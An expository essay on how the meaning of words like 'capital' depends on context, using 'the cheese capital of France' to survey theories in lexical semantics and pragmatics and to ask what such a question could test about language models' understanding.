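# How word meaning depends on context, and whether language models grasp it

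## What does "capital" mean in "the cheese capital of France"?

The meaning of a word often depends on the words around it and on what the person using it wants. Someone who asks "What is the capital of France?" wants the city where the French government sits, which is Paris. If they ask "What is the cheese capital of France?" instead, they want a place that stands out for cheese, whether or not the government sits there. Most adults understand the difference without effort. Linguists, philosophers and psychologists study how they do this, and now that computer programs can hold conversations, there is also the question of whether the programs do anything similar.

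Adding "cheese" to "the capital of France" changes what "capital" means. In the original phrase, it means the seat of government. France has only one, so a person who says it is Lyon is wrong. A cheese capital is the town people treat as the leading place for cheese. It has no comparable official status, and people may disagree about which town it is or never have considered the question. The role of "of France" changes too. It first names the country whose government sits in the city, but with "cheese" added, it names the area in which the town must rank first.

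### The senses of "capital"

A sense is one established meaning of a word, of the kind a dictionary lists. Dictionary.com's entry for *capital* lists the official seat of government as the noun's first sense. The second (the eminence sense) is "a city regarded as being of special eminence in some field of activity", as in New York being "the dance capital of the world". A usage note on the same page contrasts New York City, which people sometimes call the business capital of the world, with Albany, the official capital of New York State. Later senses include capital letters and several kinds of wealth.

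This is polysemy, in which one word has several related senses. The relation is fairly easy to see with "capital", which goes back to a Latin adjective meaning "of the head". A seat of government and a leading centre of dance both stand at the head of something. In homonymy, one word form has unrelated meanings, as with the "bank" of a river and a "bank" that lends money. Dictionary.com gives a separate headword to the "capital" that forms the top of a column, as dictionaries commonly do for homonyms. But the architectural word comes from a Latin diminutive of *caput*, "head", so the two words share a root, although a speaker with no Latin may see no link between a column and a government.

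Dictionaries also differ in which senses they list. The Collins entry that Dictionary.com reprints on the same page includes the seat of government, wealth and the top of a column, but not eminence. A reader with only Collins would have to work out "dance capital" from the seat of government, or from the adjective, which Collins glosses as "primary, chief, or principal". (Linguists dispute how far speakers store such senses and how far they derive them.) The online dictionary HyperDic has an entry for the Spanish word *capital* with an English gloss that suits the cheese question better: "a center that is associated more than any other with some activity or product". This gloss covers products as well as activities, but it requires the place to outdo every rival, while "special eminence" allows several capitals at once.

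"Cheese capital" is a noun compound, an expression that joins two or more nouns without stating how they are related. A cheese knife cuts cheese and a cheese sandwich contains it, but the form of the words doesn't mark the difference. "Cheese capital" could also mean the money a dairy has tied up in ripening cheese, or a column top carved from cheese. The words "of France" make both readings unlikely, as does the resemblance to familiar phrases like "the dance capital of the world".

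People sometimes stretch a word's established sense a little. *France, the Country of a Thousand Cheeses* (2025), on the property website My French House, calls France as a whole "the Cheese Capital of the World". Dictionary.com's definition of "capital" covers only cities, but few readers will have trouble understanding the phrase. A nonce use goes further, because it is made up for one occasion and has no established sense behind it. Suppose a guest comes back from Poligny, a cheese-making town in the Jura in eastern France, and lectures a dinner table on its cheese for an hour. One host later tells the other that he "Polignied" the whole evening. A dictionary won't help with that verb, but the other host understands it because she sat through the lecture.

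Speaker meaning is what a speaker intends to convey, as opposed to what the words conventionally mean. A visitor who opens a friend's refrigerator, finds eleven cheeses and says "So this is the cheese capital of France" is joking about how much cheese the friend has. A listener who understood only the established sense of each word would miss the joke.

### Which town is the cheese capital?

Speaker meaning also matters for the plain question, because the eminence sense of "capital" doesn't specify the kind of eminence. A town can lead in fame, output, trade or tradition, and different French towns and regions lead in different ones.

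Poligny has the most explicit claim to the word "capital", though for one hard cheese, Comté, rather than for French cheese in general. In French a *comté* is also a county, and a press release from the town's Comté visitor centre, Maison du Comté (2019), puns on this by calling Poligny the capital first of the "Comté de Grimont" and then of "Comté tout court" (simply Comté). "Capital" means a seat of government in the first case and a place eminent for its cheese in the second. The Montagnes du Jura tourist board's page, *Poligny, the delightful capital of Comté country*, repeats the title in English and mentions the visitor centre, tasting cellars and a dairy that ripens its Comté on the premises. Both texts are meant to attract visitors, and neither supports the title with a production figure or a ranking.

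Roquefort-sur-Soulzon, in the south, has a strong case based on tradition. King Charles VI gave its townspeople a monopoly on Roquefort cheese in 1411, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How Much Longer Will Roquefort Reign as the King of Cheese?*. In 1925, Roquefort became the first cheese to receive a controlled designation of origin, the French legal protection for products tied to a place. Only about 600 people still live in the town. Someone who cares more about age than legal standing might prefer Meaux, east of Paris, where producers have made Brie for more than a thousand years, according to Atlas Obscura's *La Maison du Brie de Meaux* (2024). Both cheeses are called the "king of cheeses".

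Judging by fame gives yet another answer. Maison du Camembert, a museum in the Norman village of Camembert, describes the local product as "the most famous French cheese". The village had 168 inhabitants in 2023, so calling it a capital means giving up the idea that a capital must be a city. Comté has had more recent publicity. In November 2026, a 24-month-old Comté from the Jura won the World Cheese Awards, as Neild (2026) reported in *A cheese that's been sitting on a shelf for two years*. It was the first Comté to win, in a field that Kelly (2026), in *It's official*, put at 5,330 entries from 45 countries. But the award went to a cheese, so it doesn't settle which town is the capital.

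Output is also an awkward measure, because the available figures do not rank towns. Smithsonian magazine gives Roquefort's sales as 16,000 tons in 2020, while Atlas Obscura counts Brie de Meaux in wheels, about two million a year from 80 producers. The largest claim is for a region, Auvergne in central France. France.fr's *5 minutes to learn all about Auvergne cheeses* (2024) places it among the country's biggest cheese producers, and Culture's *10 Auvergnat Cheeses You Need to Try* credits it with a fifth of the French cheese that has a protected designation of origin. That share leaves out cheese without the designation, which is much of what France makes. If someone asks for a town and cares about volume, the best reply might be that the question fits a region better.

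An importer looking for suppliers would instead want a city that hosts a major trade fair. Tours, on the Loire, hosts a cheese contest and fair every two years, and 855 cheeses from 48 countries competed there in 2023, according to Taste of France's *Top 10 cheeses in the world 2023*. Paris held another fair in June 2026. *Cheese and Dairy Products Fair 2026*, from INAO, the French institute in charge of designations of origin, ranks it among the dairy trade's leading international events. Paris is therefore a defensible answer for the importer, but someone who missed the word "cheese" would also answer Paris, so we can't tell from the answer alone whether the person noticed the word.

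### What the example could test

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, trained to predict the next piece of text. Its developers split an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the web, into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the beginning of a passage, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then computes a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that did come next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.69, 0.9 gives about 0.11, and 1 gives 0. The procedure adjusts the values slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this across the collection. Sentences about Paris make "Paris" more likely after "the capital of France is", and sentences about Poligny make "Poligny" more likely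 in passages about Comté. The network doesn't need to be given a list of word senses, although the collection may include dictionary pages. An operation called attention lets nearby words such as "cheese" affect how the network processes "capital". Developers usually train the model further on sample instructions with good replies, and on ratings of its own replies, so that it answers a question instead of merely continuing the text.

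Asking a language model what "capital" means in "the cheese capital of France" might seem to test any of four abilities. The least demanding is selecting the established sense of a word that fits the context. Here, "capital" means a place that is preeminent for something, rather than a seat of government, money or the top of a column. A program could in principle select this sense using a stored list of senses and a rule that matches each one to the words that typically appear near it. For example, a product name before "capital" would select the preeminence sense.

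To interpret a new use, such as the host's verb "Polignied", the listener has to build a meaning from what she knows of the town, the guest, the evening and how English turns nouns into verbs, because no stored list of senses is enough. The boundary between this ability and sense selection is not sharp. Someone who has learned the eminence sense of "capital" can look it up to understand "dance capital", while someone who hasn't, like the reader who owns only Collins, has to do a little inventing.

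When someone applies a concept in an unfamiliar domain, the word keeps its established sense and only the subject matter is new. A concept is a mental or internal representation of a kind or relation that can be applied to new cases and used in inference. For the eminence sense of "capital", the concept is roughly a place that comes first in some activity within some area. On a coral reef, for example, large fish may visit fixed spots to have smaller fish pick off their parasites. Given a table of visits, a person with the concept can name the cleaning capital of the reef. They can also infer that the capital would change if the cleaner fish moved, that a busier spot on another reef would not affect the answer, and that there might be no capital if visits were spread evenly. Someone who had only learned which town names tend to follow the phrase "cheese capital" could not identify the reef's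 capital or make these inferences.

Answering well also requires inferring the asker's purpose. A family planning a holiday and an importer planning a sales trip may use the same words in the same sense, but a helpful reply would send the family to Poligny or Roquefort and the importer to a trade fair. If the purpose is unclear, a good reply may be a question about it, or an answer that includes the reasons for choosing it.

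A correct answer to the cheese question is evidence of little more than that the model selected the right sense of "capital". At least one widely used dictionary lists the eminence sense, and phrases of this kind are common in the sort of writing on which developers train models. For instance, the French tourism site's page *Taste Normandy* suggests that the town of Mortagne "could be the world's capital of black pudding", because of its sausage and a festival that dates from 1963. Poligny's title appears on promotional pages in both French and English. A model that names Poligny may therefore be repeating an association between a phrase and a town without interpreting the phrase. French cheese is also a very familiar subject, so the question is an easy test of the concept.

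A wrong reply is also hard to interpret. Many people understand the question but couldn't name a cheese-making town, and a model that lacks knowledge of the Jura might fail for the same reason. If the reply is "Paris", the tester has to ask for reasons before knowing whether it is wrong. An explanation that mentions the trade fair, rather than parliament, fits the eminence sense, though a model could also draw a fluent explanation from familiar text.

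The question alone contains no clue to the asker's purpose. A tester would have to attribute the same question to the importer and then to the family, and see whether the answer changes.

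## How much of a word's meaning is fixed before anyone uses it?

Before testing whether someone understands "the cheese capital of France", a tester has to decide how much of the phrase's meaning comes from the words and how much from the situation in which a speaker uses them. Linguists and philosophers disagree about this, even for ordinary words such as "cut", "green" and "ready". Some think a speaker's memory already holds every meaning the hearer will need. Others think a word only limits what people can say with it, and that the situation supplies the rest.

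### A list of senses

The simplest account, which linguists call sense enumeration, is that the mind stores a list of senses for each word, like a dictionary, and a listener uses the context to select one. On this account, a listener who hears "cheese capital" uses the word "cheese" to work out that "capital" means a place known for something rather than a seat of government.

Some words need separate entries for their different senses. Someone who knows that a rock is a kind of stone can't infer that rock is also a kind of music. But the linguist Geoffrey Nunberg (1979), in *The Non-Uniqueness of Semantic Solutions*, argued that many related senses need no entry of their own. "Newspaper" can mean a copy that weighs five pounds or a company that fires its staff, and "chicken" can mean the bird that pecks the ground or the meat people eat in bean sauce. The same pairs of uses turn up in most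 languages whose speakers live in communities like ours, which would be an odd coincidence if each pair were an arbitrary convention of English.

Nunberg found more evidence in pointing. Someone can point at a copy of a newspaper, say "That was bought by Hearst last week", and mean the company. The word "that" has no stored senses for newspapers and companies, so the listener must get from the copy to the company some other way. His best-known example is a waiter going off duty who tells his replacement, "The ham sandwich is sitting at table 20." He means the customer who ordered it, a sense no dictionary lists for "ham sandwich", and he could also point at a ham sandwich and say "He is sitting at table 20." If the replacement uses a general ability to get from the sandwich to the customer, a reader could use the same ability to get from a newspaper to its publisher.

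A pronoun can also refer back to a noun in a different sense if the two senses are related, but not if they are unrelated. In "The newspaper has decided to change its format", the publisher makes the decision but the publication has the format, and the sentence sounds natural. "Bill gave Harry a file, and received one from Jane" can't mean that Bill handed over a tool and got a dossier back.

Someone who thinks a word's senses are simply listed can account for these facts. Noam Chomsky proposed putting the senses of "book" under one heading and those of "bank" under two, so that the rules for pronouns could treat the two words differently. Nunberg objected that this complicates the grammar and explains nothing. He granted that a long list is the same kind of device as a short one, so his argument is that listing is uneconomical and doesn't explain the facts, not that it is impossible. People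 may well memorise a common use even if they could have worked it out.

A list of senses also leaves the listener to work out what the speaker wants. The computer scientist Matthew Stone, in *Ontology and Description in Computational Semantics*, gives the example "I would like coffee". Said to a waiter, it is a request for a hot drink. Said to an ice-cream seller, it is a request for a flavour, and said to a coach who is assigning people to Team Coke and Team Coffee, it is a request to join a team. Choosing "wish for" as the sense of "like" doesn't settle which of these the speaker wants. Similarly, an importer and a family on holiday can both use the eminence sense of "capital" but need different towns. Stone also reports a more radical suggestion from the lexicographer Adam Kilgarriff, that word senses may be only groupings useful for a particular task. Stone thought it too early to accept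 or reject this.

### Senses made by rule

The linguist James Pustejovsky developed the generative lexicon so that a theory of vocabulary would not have to list every sense of a word. Its entry for "book", for example, records what kind of thing a book is, what it consists of, how it comes into being (someone writes it) and what it is for (someone reads it). Rules for combining words use this information. In "Kate began a book", an example from Falkum (2015), "began" requires an activity but a book is an object, so a rule supplies an activity from the entry, which gives "began reading" or "began writing". The lexicon therefore doesn't need another sense of "book" for the activity.

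A generative entry for "capital" might record a place, an area, and an activity in which the place leads that area. The activity would be government unless another word supplied a different one, as "cheese" does in "cheese capital". A reader could then work out that "capital" can mean a leading place, even if their dictionary omits that sense. But the entry would have to distinguish leading from ruling, since Poligny has no authority over the other cheese towns.

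No entry can cover every case. Falkum notes that Kate might equally have begun mending the book, dusting it or ripping it up. If she restores old bindings for a living, her colleagues will assume that she has started a repair. Adding every such activity to the entry would turn it into an encyclopedia of what people do with books. Defenders of the approach can say that the entry supplies only a default, which listeners drop when another reading fits the situation better. They can then keep the rules, but they have to admit that listeners also need a good deal of knowledge that the rules don't contain.

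The uses that people avoid are better evidence for rules. English speakers use the names of many animals for their meat, but they don't say "We always cook with olive" when they mean olive oil. Nunberg, in *Transfers of Meaning*, adds that speakers of Greenlandic can use the name of a tree for its wood but not the name of an animal for its meat or fur. If common sense alone produced these uses, they would probably have the same limits in every language. Nunberg had earlier stressed how similar the patterns are across languages, but by the time of this paper he thought that a full account needed general knowledge, general linguistic processes and facts about which uses each language permits.

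Nunberg had also changed his mind about which words shift. He concluded that when a driver says "I am parked out back", "I" still refers to the speaker, and "parked out back" has taken on a new meaning, the property a person has when their car is parked there. If "I" stood for the car, a person with two cars behind the building could say "We are parked out back", but people don't say that. He set two conditions on such a shift. Different properties in one domain must correspond to different properties in the other, as the places in a car park correspond to the owners of the cars. The new property must also be useful or interesting to know about. Someone fetching a car needs to know where its driver is parked, but it is hard to imagine who would need to hear "I was once driven by Ricardo Montalban" from a person whose car the actor once drove.

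Linguists still dispute how to explain sentences like "I'm the pad thai", which a diner might say to a waiter with several plates. Ward (2026), in *Equatives and Deferred Reference*, suggests that the context allows a mapping between the diner and the dish, and that no noun or predicate has to change its sense.

### Minimalism and unpronounced variables

Philosophers more often ask about whole sentences, particularly their truth conditions, the circumstances in which they are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Context-Sensitivity* begins with an undisputed case. "I am hungry" has one truth condition when John says it and another when Mary does, because "I" refers to the speaker. Philosophers disagree about how many other words depend on context in a similar way.

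Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore, in *A Tall Tale*, defend semantic minimalism, the view that very few words depend on context for their meaning. On this view, apart from obvious cases such as "I", "here", "now" and "that", a word contributes the same thing to every sentence it appears in, once the speaker has settled on one of its senses. They explain the variation people notice across contexts with a separate thesis, speech act pluralism, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Liberating Content*. This thesis holds that a sentence has one minimal content, but a speaker who utters it makes many claims at once. If Mary looks into the refrigerator and says "There are no beers", the minimal content is that no beer exists anywhere. Cappelen and Lepore accept that she asserts this too, without believing it or realising that she has.

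According to minimalism, "Poligny is the cheese capital of France" is true if and only if Poligny is the cheese capital of France, which sounds empty. On this view, whether the speaker was thinking of fame or tonnage affects what else they claimed, but not the content of the sentence.

Critics doubt that such contents exist, because nobody can say whether "Anna is ready" is true without knowing what she is supposed to be ready for. Cappelen and Lepore answer that this is a fact about people's ability to judge sentences, and that what readiness consists in is a question for metaphysics. Another minimalist, Emma Borg, takes the sentence to mean that Anna is ready for something, which is nearly always true and so tells the listener almost nothing. Read the same way, the claim that Poligny is the cheese capital would mean that it is the capital by some measure, which could also be true of Roquefort.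 Kent Bach, in *Minimalism for dummies*, says instead that some sentences are incomplete. They express nothing true or false, even relative to a context, and Bach doesn't count this as context sensitivity.

Minimalists argue that minimal content is useful even if speakers rarely have it in mind, because someone who overhears a stranger, with no idea of the stranger's purpose, can still fall back on it to understand something. They also appeal to how we report speech. Suppose Mary says "Anna is ready" once about climbing the Eiger and once about a logic exam. It seems true to report that she said both times that Anna was ready, which suggests that "ready" meant the same thing each time. Opponents reply that whoever makes the report usually knows what the two conversations were about. In *Moderately Sensitive Semantics* (2007), Leslie agrees with Cappelen and Lepore that intuitions about "what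 is said" prove little, but argues that minimalism explains communication no better than its rivals do. A listener who grasps only that Anna is ready still has to find out what she is ready for.

The philosopher Jason Stanley accepts that context affects far more sentences than minimalists allow, but he attributes these effects to unpronounced elements of sentence structure. This position is called indexicalism, after "indexical", the term for words like "I" and "now". If George answers a question about the weather in London with "It's raining", he says that it is raining in London. Stanley thinks the sentence's underlying structure is something like *rain(t, l)*, where *t* stands for a time and *l* for a place. The listener fills in *l* much as they would work out which place "here" refers to.

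His main evidence is the sentence "Whenever Bob lights a cigarette, it rains." On one reading, each time Bob lights a cigarette, it rains in the place where he lights it. The location changes with "whenever", and Stanley argues that this is possible only if the sentence's structure contains a variable that "whenever" controls. "Whichever measure the judges chose, Roquefort was the cheese capital" seems to work the same way. By this reasoning, "cheese capital" comes with a silent slot for a measure, and the importer in the earlier example fills it with trade.

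François Recanati, a French philosopher of language, objects that the longer sentence may create the slot. "In London" adds a place to "it's raining", and "whenever Bob lights a cigarette" could do so too, in which case "it's raining" on its own might have no slot at all. Cappelen and Lepore object that the argument would put hidden variables in far too many sentences. But Stanley has another argument that doesn't depend on the cigarette example. "Everyone likes Sally" can never mean that everyone likes Sally and her mother, even in a conversation about both women. If listeners could add whatever the situation suggested, it is hard to see what would stop them from adding the mother. Silent slots explain this limit, since the sentence has a slot for which people "everyone" covers but none for anyone they like besides Sally.

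### Contextualism

Contextualists hold that nearly every sentence depends on context for its truth conditions, and that often nothing in the grammar shows where. Recanati (2002), in *The Limits of Expressibility*, quotes an example from John Searle. Someone who is told to cut the grass and stabs it with a knife has failed to obey, and so has someone who is told to cut the cake and drives a lawnmower over it. Searle denies that "cut" is ambiguous. The difference comes from assumptions about lawns and cakes that neither speaker nor hearer states. If people sold strips of grass for instant lawns, slicing might be the right way to obey an order to cut the grass.

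The philosopher Jerrold Katz held that speakers can always, in principle, put into words what they leave to context, and that relying on context mainly saves words. Searle thinks that spelling everything out would never end. Someone who says "Cut the grass to two inches with a mower" still assumes that the roots will stay in the ground, and a clause about roots would bring assumptions of its own. Yet Searle had earlier defended the principle that speakers can say whatever they can mean. He maintained that the two views were compatible, but Recanati argues that they are not compatible on the natural reading of the principle.

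In Charles Travis's best-known example, which Clapp quotes, a Japanese maple leaf has turned brown and someone has painted it green as a decoration. A person sorting leaves by colour can truly call it green, but calling it green would be false if the person were describing leaves to help identify their species. The leaf and the paint are the same in both cases, and "green" seems to have its ordinary sense.

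An indexicalist could add a silent slot to "green" for the part of the object that has to be green. According to Hansen, in *Just What Is It That Makes Travis's Examples So Different, So Appealing?*, Travis thinks that no finite set of such slots will do, and that the right reading depends on how a reasonable person familiar with the activity would take the words. White plaster walls painted beige are beige for a couple choosing a rug, but not for a building superintendent who needs to know whether the plaster itself is beige, because beige plaster gives off poison gas. Vicente tries to explain such cases from word meaning alone, proposing that nouns like "leaf" have such rich meanings that they leave open how a property such as greenness applies to the object.

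Hansen reads Travis as holding that a word has a constant meaning, which limits what people can use it to say but doesn't determine what they say on a given occasion. This reading fits the examples better than that of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which places Travis among those who deny that words have conventional meanings at all. Travis also allows for exceptions, such as mathematics. Nobody has found an occasion on which "The number is even", said of four, would be false.

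These arguments rely on readers sharing the author's judgement of each case, which Hansen has reason not to take for granted. J. L. Austin told a story about an official who drives over a child's go-cart on the way to quell a riot, and had little doubt that the official did so deliberately but not intentionally. Hansen and Chemla gave people the story with Austin's comment, with the same comment but the two adverbs swapped, or with no comment. Swapping the adverbs reversed people's reactions, and those who saw no comment did not side with Austin. Travis often tells readers how to judge a case as he presents it, so he may be influencing their judgements in a similar way. Hansen proposes redesigning the examples, and the new versions could still support Travis.

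The most serious objection to contextualism is that it seems to make it hard to explain how people understand each other. Cappelen and Lepore devote a chapter of *Insensitive Semantics* to the charge that radical contextualism "Makes Communication Impossible". If what a speaker says with a sentence depends on indefinitely many unstated assumptions, a hearer who doesn't share them can't know what the speaker has said, and nobody could check them all.

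Contextualists answer that people engaged in the same kind of activity already share most of these assumptions and don't have to check them. Recanati takes up Searle's example of a customer who orders a steak with fried potatoes. The customer and the waiter both assume that the steak will arrive on the table and not encased in concrete, though neither has thought about concrete. When people's assumptions differ, they misunderstand each other, but they often notice and ask. This answer is convincing for restaurants and lawns, but less so for a letter from a distant century. Its reader may share few of the writer's assumptions and still follow much of it, which gives the minimalists' fallback content some appeal.

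### Concepts made for the occasion

Recanati distinguishes two ways that hearers use context. In saturation, the hearer must find a value for a word such as "that". Modulation is optional and can narrow a word's meaning, loosen it or transfer it to something else. "France is hexagonal" loosens the meaning of "hexagonal", because the country's borders form only a rough hexagon. The estate agents' description of France as "the Cheese Capital of the World" also loosens the meaning of "capital", if the word strictly applies only to cities. Recanati counts the ham sandwich at table 20 as transfer.

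According to relevance theory, which Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson founded and Robyn Carston has developed, hearers follow a single procedure. They try interpretations in order of how easily each comes to mind and accept the first that is as relevant as the situation led them to expect. In doing so they may build an ad hoc concept, which is narrower or broader than the concept the word normally stands for and serves only that occasion. When the visitor jokes that a friend's refrigerator is the cheese capital of France, the friend starts from the idea of a leading town and drops the requirement that the place be a town, since the visitor is looking at a shelf. This leaves roughly a place with a remarkable amount of cheese, which is enough to make the remark worth saying, so the friend stops there. Sperber and Wilson think that hearers use the same kind of inference to work out hints and other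 indirect messages, which the philosopher Paul Grice treated as a separate layer of meaning.

Pritchard, in *Analogical cognition and understanding a word*, questions whether relevance theorists' account of words fits how understanding feels or how fast it happens. They have described a word as a clue, or as a pointer to many possible concepts. But people hear meaning in speech almost as directly as they hear sound, and they can't help understanding a stranger who is sharing personal details on the telephone. A reader can take in three hundred words a minute, which seems to leave little time to work out the meaning of each one from a clue.

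Relevance theorists can reply that the inference is unconscious. The philosophers Pritchard cites on the experience of hearing speech allow that this experience may conceal complex processing. Shea (2024), in *Concepts at the Interface*, describes how a rich concept can be quick to use. The concept gives access to a large and varied store of information, but a thinker activates only a small part of it each time. The friend at the refrigerator doesn't have to review everything they know about capitals.

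Stanley's example about Sally's mother is harder to answer. "Everyone likes Sally" doesn't mean that everyone likes Sally and her mother, even when her mother is already the topic. A relevance theorist might say that adding the mother takes too much effort, but in that situation it would take hardly any. Carston and Alison Hall have proposed a solution, which Borg disputes.

### Concepts as analogies

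In *Presidential Lectures*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter takes the way words stretch to new uses as evidence that a concept is "a package of analogies". No new situation exactly matches an old one, so even recognising something as a chair or a helicopter involves seeing a likeness between it and things in memory. His example is the word "shadow". The dry land behind a mountain range lies in its rain shadow, and the bare circle under a tree after a snowfall could be called a snow shadow. A swimmer may be in the shadow of a mother who swam at the Olympics. After a war, the missing births leave something like a shadow in the population for decades. Hofstadter sees no sharp line between the standard uses and the new ones.

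"Capital" can be extended in the same way, from Paris to New York as the dance capital, then to Poligny and the refrigerator. Each use resembles the one before it closely enough for a listener to follow. But resemblances are easy to find, and not all of them justify using the word. The largest cheese in a shop ranks first among its neighbours, as a capital does, but nobody would call it the shop's cheese capital. Anyone who explains every use by analogy therefore has to explain why some analogies fail. Hofstadter concedes that his view "may be overly ambitious", and expects that good ideas are often stated too broadly at first.

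Pritchard builds on the psychologist Dedre Gentner's research on analogy, which supplies a constraint. People comparing two things look for relations they share, even when the parts look nothing alike. Asked whether AA goes with BB or with CD, they choose BB, because both pairs repeat a letter. Similarly, a concrete block that stops a car and a book that stops a marble are both obstacles. Children can learn to look for such relations. In one study, three-and-a-half-year-olds watched an experimenter hide a toy in a model room, then looked for a toy "in the same place" in another room with differently shaped furniture. They did better if they had first compared two almost identical rooms.

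Pritchard concludes that people's understanding of a word can be stable and quite specific and still extend to new cases, because they grasp a pattern of relations. For "capital", the pattern would be a place that comes first in some activity within some area. That rules out the largest cheese, which isn't a place. But the pattern is still somewhat loose, because it doesn't specify whether coming first is a matter of fame, tonnage or tradition.

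### What a competent interpreter must know

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Word Meaning* (2015) discusses what information a speaker must associate with a word to count as competent with it. In the 1950s Rudolf Carnap proposed that the speaker must know the general conditions a thing has to meet for the word to apply. These conditions are easy to state for "bachelor", but philosophers have never agreed on how to separate knowing what "house" means from knowing what houses are. What a test of competence should include depends on where one draws that line.

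If minds store lists of senses, then understanding a word requires knowing its senses and the cues for each one. A multiple-choice test with sentences about dance capitals, state capitals and invested capital would measure this directly. On Pustejovsky's account, understanding requires structured entries and rules for combining them, so the test should use familiar words in combinations that are new to the person. It could include "She began a cheese", for which a good answer would mention making the cheese or eating it.

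Minimalists hold that to understand a sentence, someone only needs to know the constant meanings of its words, its grammar and what "I" and "now" refer to. On this view, if they can't tell what an importer wants, they lack knowledge of people or trade. For Stanley, a competent interpreter must also notice when a sentence leaves a slot open for context to fill. A tester could check for this by asking which town is the cheese capital, without giving any context, and seeing whether the person asks by what measure.

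Contextualists would think all of these tests too narrow, because they hold that nobody can apply a word correctly without knowing something about the activity it is being used in. They would keep the sentence the same and change the situation, asking whether the painted leaf is green for someone sorting leaves by colour and then for someone identifying species. A relevance theorist would add cases like the refrigerator joke, in which the hearer has to work out what the speaker is trying to convey. Hofstadter and Pritchard care about seeing which relations carry over, so a good test for them would offer a wrong answer that looks like the familiar cases and a right one that doesn't.

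The same person can meet one of these standards and fail another. Someone who answers "Poligny" whenever anyone asks for the cheese capital of France has chosen the right sense of "capital", which may satisfy a minimalist. A contextualist would question giving an importer and a family on holiday the same answer, because they may mean different things by "cheese capital".

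## How do people work out which meaning a speaker intends?

An importer and a family on holiday who both ask for the cheese capital of France may need different towns, and a listener can't tell which town each needs from the words alone. According to one group of theories, people work this out by considering, usually without noticing, why the speaker chose those words for that listener. According to a rival view, people rely mostly on association. Hearing "cheese" brings to mind the sense of "capital" that means eminence, much as "bread" brings butter to mind, without the listener having to think about the speaker.

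### Meaning and intention

Paul Grice proposed in 1957 that speaker meaning consists of a set of intentions. Suppose Marie wants Luc to believe that the cheese shop is shut. On Grice's account, she means this by what she says or does if she intends Luc to believe it, to recognise that she intends this, and to believe it partly because he recognises her intention. If she walks him to the shop and he sees the dark windows, he will believe it whatever he thinks she intends, so she has shown him that the shop is shut without meaning it in Grice's sense. If she instead looks up from her shopping list and draws a finger across her throat, he has to work out what she intends him to believe.

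Grice hoped to explain word meanings in the same terms. On this view, "capital" has its established senses because speakers regularly use it to make hearers think of seats of government or leading places. A speaker can also mean something by a word with no such history, as the host did with "Polignied", as long as the hearer can recognise the intention.

Some cases don't fit Grice's original definition. A pupil who tells an examiner that Paris is the capital of France means it, but she isn't trying to make the examiner believe it. Grice later revised the definition so that the pupil only has to intend the examiner to think that she believes it. Much of the later work on comprehension keeps the central idea that hearers understand a speaker by recognising an intention.

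Grice argued that hearers can infer a speaker's intentions if they assume that the speaker is cooperating. Under his cooperative principle, speakers contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. He divided this into maxims: give as much information as the purpose needs and no more, say only what you have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. Suppose a tourist says "I need some Comté" and a local replies "There's a dairy round the corner". The tourist infers that the dairy is open and sells to the public, though the local said neither, because the reply would be pointless if the local thought otherwise. Grice called such an inference an implicature. The local can cancel the implicature that the dairy is open, without contradiction, by adding "but it's closed on Mondays".

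The maxim about quantity also explains why a single extra word can matter. *Audience Design in Meaning and Reference* (Clark and Murphy, 1982) describes a woman who owns only one car and says "My Ferrari is out front." "Car" would have been enough to identify it, so hearers look for another reason and conclude that she wants to impress them. Similarly, someone who wants to know where the French government sits has no reason to put "cheese" in front of "capital", so a hearer who assumes that the word has a purpose will look for another sense of "capital".

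### Common ground

A hearer can make these inferences only with the right knowledge, and the speaker has to judge whether the hearer has it. The psychologist Herbert Clark called this knowledge common ground, meaning what the people in a conversation know or assume together and take each other to know. Suppose Anne mentions "the man you met yesterday" to Pierre, who met a dozen men yesterday. If Anne was present only when he met Jacques, Pierre can work out that she means Jacques. He reasons that she must expect him to identify the man easily, and that Jacques is the only one they both know he met. This reasoning relies on what Clark and Murphy call the design assumption, that the speaker has chosen the words so that this particular listener can find a unique interpretation.

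People can't directly observe what others know, so they estimate common ground from a few kinds of evidence. Two people who recognise each other as Parisians can take for granted whatever every Parisian knows. They can also rely on what they have seen together and what someone has already mentioned in their conversation. The dinner hosts share these last two kinds of evidence about the guest who lectured on Poligny, so they can understand each other's use of "Polignied", which would baffle a neighbour.

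Clark and two colleagues tested the design assumption on the Stanford University campus. One of them handed students a photograph of President Ronald Reagan standing beside his budget director, David Stockman. In a separate survey, people had said they assumed everyone knew Reagan but not Stockman. When the experimenter asked "You know who this man is, don't you?", students named Reagan. When he asked "Do you have any idea at all who this man is?", only two of 20 took him to mean Reagan. The only description, "this man", fit both figures, so the students used the rest of the question, which implied that they would probably know the man in the first case and probably wouldn't in the second.

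The questions in that experiment were worded differently, so the results might only show that phrases like "any idea at all" tend to go with obscure people. Clark and Murphy also discuss an example in which the words stay the same. Anne says that Claude climbed the old clock tower and then waited for a rescue, and Pierre replies "I wonder why." If both know that Claude climbs up and down the tower every week, Pierre is wondering why Claude waited. If they know Claude as a parachutist who likes to drop onto tall buildings and wait there, Pierre is wondering why Claude climbed this one. The example is invented, but it is hard to see how the words alone could produce both readings.

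Sometimes a hearer has to infer a speaker's goal as well as what they are referring to. In *Making Sense of Nonce Sense*, Clark describes an experiment in which an assistant telephoned restaurants around Palo Alto, California, and asked one of two questions. When she asked "Do you accept American Express cards?", every restaurateur who could say yes simply said yes. When she asked "Do you accept credit cards?", 84 per cent of those who could say yes said it, and 46 per cent listed the cards they took. According to Clark, the restaurateurs imagined what the caller was trying to achieve. Someone who asks about American Express probably has that card, so she knows from a "yes" that she can pay for dinner. Someone who asks about credit cards in general still needs to know whether the restaurant takes hers.

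But restaurateurs answer questions about payment every week, and some may have learned from experience that callers who ask about credit cards want a list of the cards accepted. The result is therefore good evidence that people respond to a caller's likely goal, but weaker evidence that they work out that goal anew during each call.

### New uses of old words

Clark mainly argues against the idea that listeners choose from a stored list of senses, which he calls the sense-selection assumption. In a story he invents, his friend Max has a habit of sneaking up on people and stroking the backs of their legs with a teapot. When another friend says that Max "tried to teapot a policeman", anyone who knows about the habit understands. To anyone else, the verb could mean hitting someone with a teapot, turning them into one, or many other things. Nobody could list every possible sense in advance, and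 the right one depends on what the speaker and hearer both know.

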